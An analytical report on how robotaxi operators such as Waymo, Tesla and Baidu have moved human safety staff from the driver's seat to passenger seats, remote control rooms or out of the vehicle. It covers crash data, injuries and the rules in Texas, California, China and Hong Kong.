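In early 2020, Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and only 5% to 10% of them were driverless. By January 2026 it was giving more than 450,000 driverless rides a week in four states, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), a filing to California's public utilities regulator. Waymo still uses safety drivers for testing. It calls them autonomous specialists, and some work for a contractor, Transdev.

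When Waymo enters a new area, its staff first study local driving habits and laws and update the software accordingly. The cars must then pass a validation process before they operate without a driver, and Waymo continues to monitor them once they do. California law also requires a company to test with a safety driver before it can apply to test without one.

Specialists can take over whenever they choose, and Waymo trains them to do so for safety, to obey traffic law, or to respect "community values". Waymo says they are more likely to take over when traffic is unusual. When a car encounters conditions it isn't designed for, it alerts the specialist, who may continue the trip manually where a driverless car would have to stop.

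The description of operating conditions in Waymo's 2026 filing sets no mileage, failure rate or other pass mark that validation must meet before the company removes the specialist. In 2020, Schwall and colleagues described a combination of road testing, closed-course tests and simulation. Waymo added each takeover by a safety driver to a library of scenarios, which it used to test later versions of the software. Severe crashes were too rare to measure on the road, so the company relied on staged and simulated emergencies.

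A count of prevented crashes leaves out this benefit of having a safety driver. For example, the four right turns around Phoenix gave Waymo four recorded cases on which to test a correction, and any correction would then protect cars with nobody in them.

Waymo has published less about how many specialists ride together, but a crash in Los Angeles suggests that they have sometimes ridden alone. Shortly before 1 am on 13 May 2024, a car doing about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone hit the back of a Waymo vehicle that was driving itself on a freeway, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. The police account mentions only one person in the Waymo, a specialist in the driver's seat, who took control after the impact, stopped on the hard shoulder and later went to hospital with back pain.

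The specialist probably could not have prevented that crash, but may have prevented a second crash by getting the damaged car out of a freeway lane at night. In its 2020 account of fatigue management, Waymo mentioned education and drowsiness monitoring but gave no limit on hours. A specialist alone on a freeway after midnight depends more on those measures than one with a colleague to talk to.

### The record without anyone on board

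Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, the cars had driven about 271 million miles around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures for all injury crashes come from Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | Crashes avoided | Crashes Waymo had (calculated) |
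|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | About 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | About 80 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | About 185 |

Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion from less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute had to work out from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined, from several companies, met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

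Many of the remaining serious crashes start with someone else's mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found a striking number of serious errors by other drivers.

These figures are good evidence that Waymo was right, on the whole, to remove the safety driver where it did. They also limit how much safety a driver could still add there. About 80 airbag crashes in 271 million miles is one every 3.4 million miles. A specialist who supervised 25,000 miles a year would encounter one about every 135 years, and could not prevent all of them. In the 2019 data, cars without a safety driver's help would have had an airbag-level contact about every 870,000 miles. The comparison is rough because the 2019 figure rests on seven events, most of them simulated,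 but it is consistent with the software having improved a great deal.

The driverless cars' record is almost no guide to the safety of the cars that still carry staff, because Waymo uses specialists where its software is least proven, such as in new cities, and removes them once the software has passed its tests. If the staffed cars crashed more often, that wouldn't mean the specialists made them less safe, just as a higher death rate in intensive care doesn't mean the nurses are harming patients. To measure how many crashes specialists prevent, Waymo would have to repeat the 2020 replays with current data, preferably with outsiders checking the models.

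### Injuries to the people on board

Safety drivers also risk injury themselves. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes an August 2026 investigation by the news site TechCrunch, based on injury data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The investigation found at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025 among test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The injuries included whiplash and sprains, and dozens of cases involved time off work.

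Transdev alone reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Richman describes a driver who missed 175 days after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path. In another case, a Waymo car reversed unexpectedly, and the fast-moving steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

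Zoox's test drivers said its modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, often for things that were not there. One employee said the whole system sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly, even at high speed.

Calculating an injury rate from these numbers would require knowing how many miles or hours the drivers worked, and Waymo and Zoox have both been testing on a large scale. Not every hard stop was a mistake, and braking violently for children may well have been the right choice even though it injured an employee's neck. But braking for false alarms hurts people without preventing a crash, so Uber's worry about false alarms in Tempe was reasonable, even though the one-second delay it used to address them was dangerous.

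The hand injury is harder to prevent through design. A safety driver who keeps both hands close to the wheel can take over sooner but is more likely to be hurt if the wheel spins. Moving the driver to another seat would remove that danger, but the driver would no longer be able to steer.

California's new reports should provide more detail about the braking. Companies must report each time the software brakes harder than 5 m/s² (about half of full braking on a dry road) for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s (7 mph). The requirement applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or higher, so it excludes many of the city streets where test drivers work.

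## Tesla: from a monitor in the passenger seat to an empty car

Tesla opened its Austin service on 22 June 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. An employee rode in the front passenger seat of each Model Y, with buttons to stop the car or make it pull over, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that often criticises Tesla. Before Waymo launched its own service in Austin, it tested there for six months with a safety driver and six months without one.

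Over the next 17 months, Tesla moved the employee between seats and then, in most places, out of the car.

| From | Area | Tesla employee in the car |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Austin | Front passenger seat |
| July 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Driver's seat |
| September 2025 | Austin | Driver's seat on trips that used highways, passenger seat on others |
| January 2026 | Austin | Nobody in a few cars |
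| April 2026 | Dallas, Houston | Nobody |
| July 2026 | Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Nobody |
| August 2026 | Austin | Nobody on any ride that an outside project logged |
| November 2026 | Fort Worth, San Antonio | Nobody |

The Bay Area service still has an employee in the driver's seat. Tesla calls this employee a "safety monitor", the same title it uses for employees in the passenger seat, although the one in the driver's seat has a safety driver's controls.

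### What the monitor could do

In a video from the first days of the service, a robotaxi turned towards its drop-off point just as a UPS truck was reversing into the same spot. The monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen, and the car stopped without hitting the truck, Futurism reported. A stop command was enough because the truck was close ahead and both vehicles were moving slowly. But finding a button on a touchscreen probably takes longer than pressing a pedal, and the monitor may have to look away from the road.

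Some monitors rode with a thumb on the passenger door release, so observers guessed that it had a second use. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* (2025) describes the monitors as having their fingers on a "kill switch". Whichever button they used, it stopped the car. Monitors had no pedals in the passenger seat and could at best lean across to the steering wheel or the horn.

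A monitor in the passenger seat also had to change seats to drive a stuck car. During a test ride by Ark Invest, an investment firm that owns Tesla shares, a robotaxi failed to make a left turn and got stuck in traffic. The monitor had to get out among the other cars, move to the driver's seat and drive the rest of the trip. Another monitor took over the driving within days of the launch, and Futurism could not establish why he had not left it to a remote operator.

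Electrek is right that an employee at the wheel has more ways to correct a mistake than one in the passenger seat. Its claim that Tesla chose the passenger seat purely for appearances is too strong, because Motional and Cruise had used the same seat to test their software more strictly. But a company normally tests with a safety driver in the same area before moving the employee to the passenger seat, and Tesla was already carrying members of the public.

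### Texas law and the move to the driver's seat

On 1 September 2025, Tesla extended the Austin service to highways and put the employee in the driver's seat for those trips. In a statement that ArenaEV quoted, the company called this "a self-imposed cautious first step toward expanding to highways".

Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggested that a new state law might be the real reason for the move. Before that law, Texas relied on Senate Bill 2205, a 2017 law that let companies operate vehicles without a human driver if the vehicles obeyed traffic laws, carried recording devices and met federal standards. Since the car could legally drive empty, an employee could sit in any seat.

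Senate Bill 2807 took effect the day Tesla expanded its service to highways. The law still allows driverless operation, but companies must report safety data and give emergency services a plan for dealing with their vehicles. The system must qualify as Level 4 or 5 and reach a minimal risk condition when it fails. The state can withdraw authorisation from a company that does not meet these requirements. Electrek's theory is that putting a person at the wheel made the robotaxi a Level 2 driver-assistance car again, so Tesla could keep operating without meeting the new standard.

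The theory fits the date, but it doesn't explain why Tesla moved the employee only for highway trips, since a legal need for a driver would have applied on every street. The licensing requirement also seems to have arrived later, because EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) still described it in June 2026 as something new regulations would bring.

Tesla's own explanation is more convincing, because a person at the wheel can steer onto the shoulder instead of stopping in a fast lane. But in giving that reason, Tesla accepted that a monitor in the passenger seat offers less protection, at least at highway speeds.

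Texas has not used its new powers to keep Tesla's fleet small. By 4 December 2026, the state had registered 1,958 Tesla vehicles for driverless operation, though not all were carrying passengers. Nevada approved only ten of the 5,000 Tesla requested, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*.

### California's permits

California lets companies remove the driver only in stages, and two agencies issue the permits. The DMV decides whether a company may operate an automated vehicle on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers in it, under permits it created between 2018 and 2020.

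| Agency | Permit | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Testing with a driver | Tests with an employee in the driver's seat, ready to take over |
| DMV | Driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel |
| DMV | Deployment | Use by the public, outside a test programme |
| Utilities commission | Pilot, with a driver or driverless | Passenger rides without fares |
| Utilities commission | Deployment, with a driver or driverless | Passenger rides with fares |

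The California DMV's permit for testing with a driver requires someone in the driver's seat, so a monitor in the passenger seat doesn't satisfy it. Tesla would have needed a driverless testing permit to copy its Austin arrangement in San Francisco. Cruise had that permit when it put an employee in the passenger seat there.

Tesla's Bay Area service avoids most of these stages. The employee drives a car with Tesla's supervised driver assistance switched on, so legally the ride resembles one in a chauffeured car. Tesla needed only the charter permit that a limousine company would need, which it obtained in 2025. Tesla put its employees in different seats in the two states because Texas let it choose and California did not. The difference is not evidence of which city's streets its software handled better.

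### What the monitors did in 17 crashes

Companies that operate automated vehicles must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For almost a year, Tesla was the only operator to withhold all its crash descriptions, saying they contained confidential business information. It released them in May 2026.

Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, reproduced all 17 descriptions. Every crash happened with a monitor in the car. They fall into four groups:

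| What happened | Crashes | Crashes with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | 1 |
| The software hit a stationary object | 6 | 0 |
| A remote operator hit a stationary object | 2 | 1 |
| A dog ran into the car | 1 | 0 |

In most of the first group of crashes, the Tesla was standing still, and a monitor could have done little about a truck rolling into the back of it. In one case, a driver reversed the wrong way out of a parking aisle towards a Tesla moving at 6 mph, and a person at the wheel of the Tesla might have sounded the horn.

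The six times the software hit an object are a better test of the monitor. It hit a metal chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into a street, an electrical pole, the side of a parked tow truck, and two kerbs, one after a puncture. Four of these impacts were at 6 mph or less. A car at 6 mph stops in about half a metre, so a monitor who saw the chain from five metres away would have had more than a second and a half to press the button.

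None of the 17 descriptions mentions a monitor pressing it. Two mention a monitor asking for remote help, one mentions a monitor's injury, and the rest record only that a monitor was present. The monitor's seat may be part of the reason. The tow truck scraped the Tesla's left mirror and the pole was behind the car, and both gaps are hard to judge from the front right seat. A monitor may also have seen the object and expected the car to stop, as the drivers on Volvo's test track did.

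These reports can't show how often monitors prevented crashes, because prevented crashes aren't reported. The near miss with the UPS truck is known only because a passenger filmed it. Even so, Waymo's cars with safety drivers hit no stationary objects in Phoenix, while Tesla's cars hit six in a much shorter distance while the software was driving. Better software may account for much of that difference, and better controls for some of it.

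Both injuries were minor, and monitors probably suffered both. One monitor reported pain after an SUV hit the back of a Tesla that was moving forward at 2 mph. The other injury happened when a remote operator drove a car with no passengers into a fence, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

### How Electrek reached one crash per 55,000 miles

Before Tesla released the descriptions, outsiders could only count the crashes. In January 2026, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* used the nine crashes Tesla had reported for July to November 2025 and a distance of about 500,000 miles, read from a chart in Tesla's fourth-quarter results. That is roughly one crash every 55,000 miles.

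Electrek compared this with two figures for human drivers. Americans have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which made the robotaxis look nine times worse. But drivers often don't call the police about a scraped bumper. When Electrek added an estimate of unreported crashes, the human figure became one every 200,000 miles.

Human drivers have about 20 police-reported crashes per ten million miles. The estimate of one crash every 200,000 miles, or 50 per ten million, includes an assumed 30 that go unreported. The robotaxis crashed between three and four times as often as that estimate.

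Even the lower baseline may not be a fair comparison, because the nine reports include a pedicab brushing a wing mirror, which few drivers would count as a crash. They also include the incidents with the dog and the chain. In five of the nine, someone else hit the Tesla.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study counted 22% of crashes as worth reporting to the police. If the same share held for Tesla, this rough correction would leave about two of the nine crashes, or one every 250,000 miles. The institute's rate for human drivers, as TechSpot reported it, works out to one every 246,000 miles.

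Two crashes are far too few to establish that the robotaxis matched human drivers, but they show how much the "nine times worse" claim depends on what counts as a crash. Electrek was right that a car monitored by a trained employee should do better than an ordinary driver, and nothing in the figures suggests that Tesla's cars did.

A later estimate of the crash rate was almost the same. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes over about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this with Tesla's own figure for human drivers, a minor collision every 229,000 miles, and concluded that humans were four times safer.

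### Taking the monitor out

Electrek reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeatedly promised in late 2025 to remove the monitors by the end of the year. Tesla began offering public rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the company was "starting with a few unsupervised vehicles" among others that still had monitors, and would increase the proportion of unsupervised vehicles over time (Awan, 2026, *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin*).

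According to The Drive, a rider's video showed the monitors following the robotaxi in other Tesla cars. Someone in a following car has to look past the robotaxi to see much of the road, and can intervene only over a radio link, if there is one. That person is well placed to help after a breakdown but poorly placed to prevent a crash.

Tangermann (2026) reported in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that within about a week, Tesla appeared to have paused the rides without monitors. Monitors were still on board during two crashes in Austin in March. In April, Tesla opened services without monitors in Dallas and Houston.

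By August, Tesla appeared to have removed the monitors from all its Austin robotaxis. Robotaxi Tracker, a project that collects records mainly from riders' phones, logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, none with a monitor on board. The Next Web pointed out that the tracker's creator had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team, and that part of the apparent change came from better data. Riders' posts on social media supported the finding.

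That same month, a passenger filmed an Austin robotaxi creeping toward a line of plastic posts, reversing, creeping forward again and then driving through them. The posts had been there since at least February 2024. A monitor in the passenger seat could easily have stopped this kind of failure, because the car was slow, the posts were in front of it and its back-and-forth movement gave plenty of warning.

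### Who took over the monitor's duties

Tesla divided the monitor's work between its software, its passengers and its remote staff.

| Duty | With a monitor | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error that the software misses | Monitor | Nobody, unless a passenger does |
| Stopping the car | Monitor's stop command | Passenger's request to stop or pull over |
| Moving a stuck car | Remote operator, or the monitor after changing seats | Remote operator or field staff |
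| Helping passengers | Monitor | Support staff over an audio link |

In September 2026, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. It has a stop button in the ceiling, which Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* tells passengers to press only in an emergency. Pressing it signals the car to pull over at once, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support staff. Passengers have no training and no duty to watch the road, so the button is more useful for getting help when someone feels ill than for preventing a crash.

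Tesla described its remote operators in a letter of 26 March 2026 to US Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating how companies use them. Markey's office published the letter in the same file as Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the truck developer Aurora's reply. Tesla's operators work in Austin and Palo Alto and can talk to riders, unlock doors, restart systems, change the route or move the car a short distance.

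As a last resort, they can also drive the car. They can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for field staff or a police officer. This is also safer for employees than getting out into traffic, which the monitor on Ark Invest's ride had to do.

But the remote operators can't connect to a car whenever they like. They wait in a queue for requests from a car or a rider, and a silent failure produces no request. The software that drove through the posts may not have detected that it needed help, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the car approved the manoeuvre. Remote operators can therefore take over the monitor's job of helping a stuck car, but not the job of watching the road.

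Tesla's public statements about remote control have been hard to reconcile. Tangermann reported that in February 2026 Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, told a Senate hearing that the driving controls "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". The letter describing remote driving followed seven weeks later. Moravy was talking about security, and the letter says the car's own system has to grant access. But a senator who heard only his answer would have been surprised to learn that remote operators had already crashed two cars.

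In both cases, the car had stopped and the monitor had asked for help. In July 2025, a remote operator turned left across the street, mounted a kerb and hit the fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel both times, but the federal descriptions list the monitor only as "present", and in July 2025 the Austin monitors were riding in the passenger seat. A monitor who has just asked a remote operator for help may also be slow to overrule that operator.

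A third crash followed in Houston, where a Model Y stopped on a dead-end residential road and a remote operator took over, according to ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*. Electrek (2026) found that Tesla's report on this crash was the first of its 22 crash reports to list the driver as remote.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, puts the number of crashes with a remote operator driving at five by late November. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox include no such crash. Aurora, Nuro and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, told Markey that their remote staff, like Motional's, do not drive the vehicles. The 10 mph limit keeps these crashes minor, but an operator who sees the street through cameras seems more likely to misjudge a kerb than someone sitting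 in the car.

Markey had also asked how often remote staff step in, whether they had contributed to any crashes, and how long the delay on the link is. Tesla skipped those questions in its letter and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Without those answers, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the monitor's job remote staff have taken over and how much is no longer done.

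### Crash rates before and after

Tesla's driverless cars had 24 reported crashes between May and September 2026 and had driven nearly two million miles by the end of that period, according to Motorhead. These figures allow a rough comparison with the months when monitors were on board.

| | Reported crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 14 | About 800,000 | About 57,000 |
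| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 83,000 |

The crash rate fell by about 30% after the monitors left, but with so few crashes, chance could explain the difference. The top row omits five later crashes with monitors on board because there is no matching mileage figure. The lower row is also sensitive to dates. In October, Tesla put its driverless total at more than 3.3 million miles, so the fleet was growing fast enough that getting the dates wrong by a week or two would noticeably change the result.

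Motorhead emphasises that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the distance driven rose faster, so crashes per mile apparently fell. On 22 July, Elluswamy told investors that the driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Up to then, the cars had one reported crash every 42,000 to 63,000 miles, depending on how many of July's crashes came before he spoke. For the rest of the period, they had one every 90,000 to 108,000 miles. Tesla has not defined "notable", so its claim can't be checked.

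Several other things changed along with the monitor:

- **Software.** Tesla kept revising it, so the driverless cars ran later versions than most of the monitored ones.
- **Areas and roads.** The monitored crashes all happened in Austin. The driverless miles also come from Dallas, Houston and Florida, and Tesla chose where and when to remove the monitor.
- **Hours.** Tesla moved all eight driverless areas to 24-hour service only in November 2026, so the figures include fewer miles in the small hours than later ones will.
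- **Reporting.** By October 2025, the regulator had opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Reports for the latest months may still be missing. NHTSA has also been correcting cases in which companies confused automated driving systems with Level 2 driver assistance.
- **Detection.** A monitor feels a tyre scrape a kerb. An empty car may record the same scrape less reliably, which would make driverless operation look safer than it is.

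The figures therefore show no sign that crashes became more frequent after the monitors left, but the monitors may still have been preventing some. If the software improved by half over the same months, that improvement could have hidden a substantial loss of protection.

Comparing staffed cars with empty ones is as misleading for the Cybercab as for Waymo. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the car's first two months. Four happened in driverless service, at about 5 mph or less. The two that caused injuries happened with a test driver on board, according to Webtekno's Turkish report *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Those cars were in higher-speed trials, and the speed is a likelier cause of the injuries than the driver's presence.

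Tesla's Bay Area cars would make a more useful comparison, since they come from the same company and have a person with full controls. But in federal data their technology counts as Level 2 driver assistance, like that of the cars Tesla sells to the public, and none of the 17 robotaxi reports came from California. To allow anyone to measure the effect of having that person in the driver's seat, Tesla would have to publish the Bay Area fleet's mileage, crashes and takeovers separately, along with the Austin monitors' stop commands.

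## China and Hong Kong: rules that move the person seat by seat

The authorities in Beijing and Hong Kong decide where the safety associate sits, unlike in Texas, where Tesla could choose the seat. They have let companies move the associate away from the steering wheel in steps. China also has a national rule on how many people a commercial service needs to watch its vehicles, but it doesn't specify a seat.

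### How many people the transport ministry wants

China's national rule is in the Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, announced on 5 December 2023. The ministry calls the person responsible for watching a vehicle a "safety officer". The term covers both safety associates, who ride in the vehicle, and remote operators, who supervise it from elsewhere.

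The requirement depends on the service and the level of automation. Conditional, high and full automation in the Chinese standard correspond to SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5.

| Service | Conditional or high automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| City buses, trams and coaches | One driver or safety officer on board | One driver or safety officer on board |
| Taxis | One safety officer on board | Remote safety officers allowed, at least one for every three taxis |
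| Freight | A safety officer on board "in principle" | A safety officer on board "in principle" |

A city government must approve remote supervision of taxis, and can do so only for designated areas. For freight, the words "in principle" seem to allow exceptions, but the ministry does not list any. Local authorities may set stricter requirements.

According to China Daily (2024), Li Bin, deputy director of the ministry's highway research institute, said the ministry had considered the different commercial models of automated driving. That may explain why the rules differ by service, but not why a fully automated bus needs someone on board when a fully automated taxi does not.

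Taken literally, the exception for taxis covers almost nothing. The best-known Chinese robotaxis belong to Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu. Hong Kong's Transport Department classed them as Level 4, or high automation, in the Islands District Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Trial Scheme in North Lautau* (2025), a briefing for local councillors. Each of these taxis should therefore carry a safety officer. But Beijing opened a commercial pilot with nobody in the car in July 2023, according to a headline in APAS's *Auto News August 2023* (2023), a bulletin from a Hong Kong vehicle research centre.

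The mismatch probably arises because the guidelines apply to vehicles that have passed national product approval, while Beijing's robotaxis were probably running under separate rules for pilot programmes. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, also interprets the exception loosely, as one for "driverless taxis". It had not seen a final version of the guidelines by October 2025.

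### One remote officer for three taxis

Under the minimum ratio, a remote officer can supervise no more than three taxis. A company with 300 fully automated taxis on the road would need at least 100 remote officers on duty. If it ran the taxis around the clock in three shifts, it would need 300 officers a day, compared with 900 if every taxi had an officer on board.

The ministry did not explain in the guidelines why it chose three. If a remote officer looks at three video feeds in turn, for two seconds each, every taxi goes unwatched for four seconds at a time. At 50 km/h, a taxi covers about 56 metres in that time, almost the whole distance to the pedestrian in the earlier example.

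The officer could instead wait for a taxi to send a help request, as Tesla's remote operators do, but that is reasonable only if the taxis can already detect when they need help.

Remote supervision may eventually have its own detailed rules. The transport ministry's research academy wrote the drafting notes for an industry standard on how remote safety officers should work in robotaxi trials (中国交通运输协会, *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范编制说明*, 2025).

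### Beijing's order of seats

Beijing opened driverless testing in October 2021, with Baidu and its rival Pony.ai as the first participants, according to 中国电子报 (2022), a Chinese electronics-industry newspaper. The cars could encounter unprotected left turns, temporary roadworks, rain and blowing dust. "Driverless" meant that only the driver's seat had to be empty.

CarNewsChina's *Beijing opened 1,000 km of driverless test roads* (2022) lists three stages of driverless testing. The safety officer first sits in the front passenger seat, then in the rear seat, and finally works outside the vehicle.

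By May 2022, both companies also had permission to carry passengers with the driver's seat empty. Baidu started with ten cars and planned to add 30 more. Pony.ai reported 200,000 km of "driverless" testing across China by April, but the term included cars with a safety officer in another seat.

Moving the person from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat removes the most protection, because they lose the steering wheel and pedals and typically keep only a stop command. In the rear seat, they also lose some of the forward view and can no longer lean across to the wheel. Once outside the car, they can detect braking, a passenger calling out or smoke only through whatever sensors the company has fitted.

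But moving the person out of the car can also let them steer again. Baidu told 中国电子报 that its safety arrangements had three layers: the car's own software, redundant monitoring, and "parallel driving", its name for remote driving. If a lorry drifts in from the side, someone in the back seat can at best stop the car, while a remote operator with full control might steer away. The remote operator would have to notice the lorry on camera and send the command in time. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second of delay in the data link.

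Protection therefore doesn't shrink steadily from one stage to the next. A company could complete the rear-seat stage without problems and still not know how well its remote operators can drive.

### Who decides when a company may move on

Beijing involves more parties in approving a permit than California and Texas, where regulators rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Under 北京市经济和信息化局's *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*, the city's trial rules for road tests, a committee of outside experts assesses each application. A joint group of transport officials, traffic police and the economy bureau then confirms it. An authorised third party follows the tests, collects the data and handles daily supervision.

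Beijing's draft standard for tests on closed sites, 北京市市场监督管理局's *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范*, also lists human takeovers and driverless operation as separate tests, along with emergency avoidance. Testing them separately makes sense, because a car that hands over smoothly to a person may still do something dangerous when nobody is there to take over.

Shanghai's draft *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, from 上海市经济和信息化委员会, would vary requirements by level of automation, road risk and project stage, from road testing to commercial operation. This is closer to Pennsylvania's 2018 rule, which made the need for a second person depend on the road's speed limit, but a risk rating can account for more than speed. For example, a residential street full of parked cars could rank as riskier than a faster road with no pedestrians.

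### Hong Kong's backup operators

Hong Kong had allowed individual trials of automated vehicles since 2017 and introduced a dedicated regulation and code of practice for them on 1 March 2024. A company now needs a pilot licence from the Transport Department, and the licence conditions fix the routes, hours, number of cars and position of the staff. Anyone who uses a car in a way that breaks these conditions risks a fine and two years in prison. Pennsylvania, by contrast, could only ask companies to carry a second person.

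Baidu received its first licence in November 2024. The department allowed one car at a time on a set route around the airport, with a safety associate on board, as the Hong Kong Transport Department's *Transport Department issues pilot licence for autonomous vehicle* explains. Hong Kong calls this person an in-vehicle backup operator. The duties appear in the February edition of the Hong Kong Transport Department's *Conditions of Pilot Licence* (2026), which required the operator to:

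- sit in the driver's seat;
- monitor the car and its surroundings, and take control when necessary;
- drive the car whenever it leaves automated mode;
- stay in close contact with the remote operator, if there is one.

In another pilot licence, the Hong Kong Transport Department treats the backup operator as the driver under traffic law whenever the car is operating. An operator who looks away at the wrong moment could therefore face the same charges as a careless driver, even though the software chose the manoeuvre. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this position.

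Traffic in Hong Kong keeps left, but Baidu's cars have the steering wheel on the left, so the operator sits next to the kerb. This gives the operator a good view of anyone stepping off the pavement but makes it harder to see past a lorry before overtaking.

### From the driver's seat to a control room

The department relaxed Baidu's conditions in steps. The table covers the airport trials and the later extension to the nearby districts of Tung Chung and Sunny Bay.

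| From | Area | Who watches each car | Cars in automated mode at once | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Airport Island | Operator in driver's seat | 1 | No |
| February 2025 | Airport Island | Operator in driver's seat | 5 | No |
| April 2025 | Airport Island | Operator in driver's seat | 10 | A few, from late April |
| February 2026 | Airport Island | Operator in driver's seat, with a remote operator for some cars | 20 | Yes |
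| February 2026 | Tung Chung and Sunny Bay | Operator in driver's seat | 8 | No |
| July 2026 | Airport Island, driverless route | Remote operator only | 3 | No |
| July 2026 | Airport Island, passenger route | Operator in driver's seat, with a remote operator for some cars | 10 | Yes |
| July 2026 | Tung Chung and Sunny Bay | Operator in driver's seat, with a remote operator for some cars | 8 | Yes |

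Hong Kong did not move the safety driver to the front passenger seat or the rear seats, as Beijing did. In February 2026, it added a remote operator and kept the safety driver in place, to prepare for "replacing in-vehicle backup operators with remote backup operators", China Daily (2026) reported. Five months later, one route began running without a safety driver in the car.

The Hong Kong Transport Department made that change cautiously. The July edition of its *Conditions of Pilot Licence* (2026) cut the number of cars running at once from 20 to three and barred passengers from them. Staff from Baidu, the manufacturers and the department may still ride, but they have no duty to watch the road. Each remote operator may supervise only one car and can take full or partial control of it.

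Baidu therefore needs one person on this route instead of two, but it does not yet have one person watching several cars. Hong Kong requires three times as many people per car as the transport ministry's minimum.

The conditions also require a manager in the control room, who must make sure the remote operators are sober, rested and not using unauthorised devices. A manager in the same room should notice a distracted operator much sooner than Uber's managers, who rarely checked their videos.

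The remote operator's legal position is less clear. The Hong Kong Transport Department expressly applies the law on drivers to operators in the car, but the July conditions contain no such clause for operators in the control room. The wider regulation may fill that gap. Pennsylvania's advisory committee had raised a similar question when it discussed who should receive the citation if a remote driver crashes.

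Removing the person also creates problems with vehicle rules. On 23 July 2026, the Hong Kong Transport Department's *自動駕駛車輛測試及先導使用改變效力公告（1／2026）* (2026) conditionally exempted the Airport Authority's automated vehicles on a separate route from certain requirements for a driver's compartment and mirrors.

### What five months with two operators could show

Keeping the safety driver while testing the remote operator has a clear advantage over Beijing's sequence, because someone on board can still steer and brake if the data link fails or the remote operator misses a pedestrian. In Beijing, the safety officer gives up the steering wheel and brake before the remote stage begins.

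However, the safety driver can hide the remote operator's mistakes. If ten hazards needed a takeover and the safety driver handled eight before the remote operator reacted, the records would list eight successful takeovers from the car, but nobody would know how many of those the remote operator would have handled alone.

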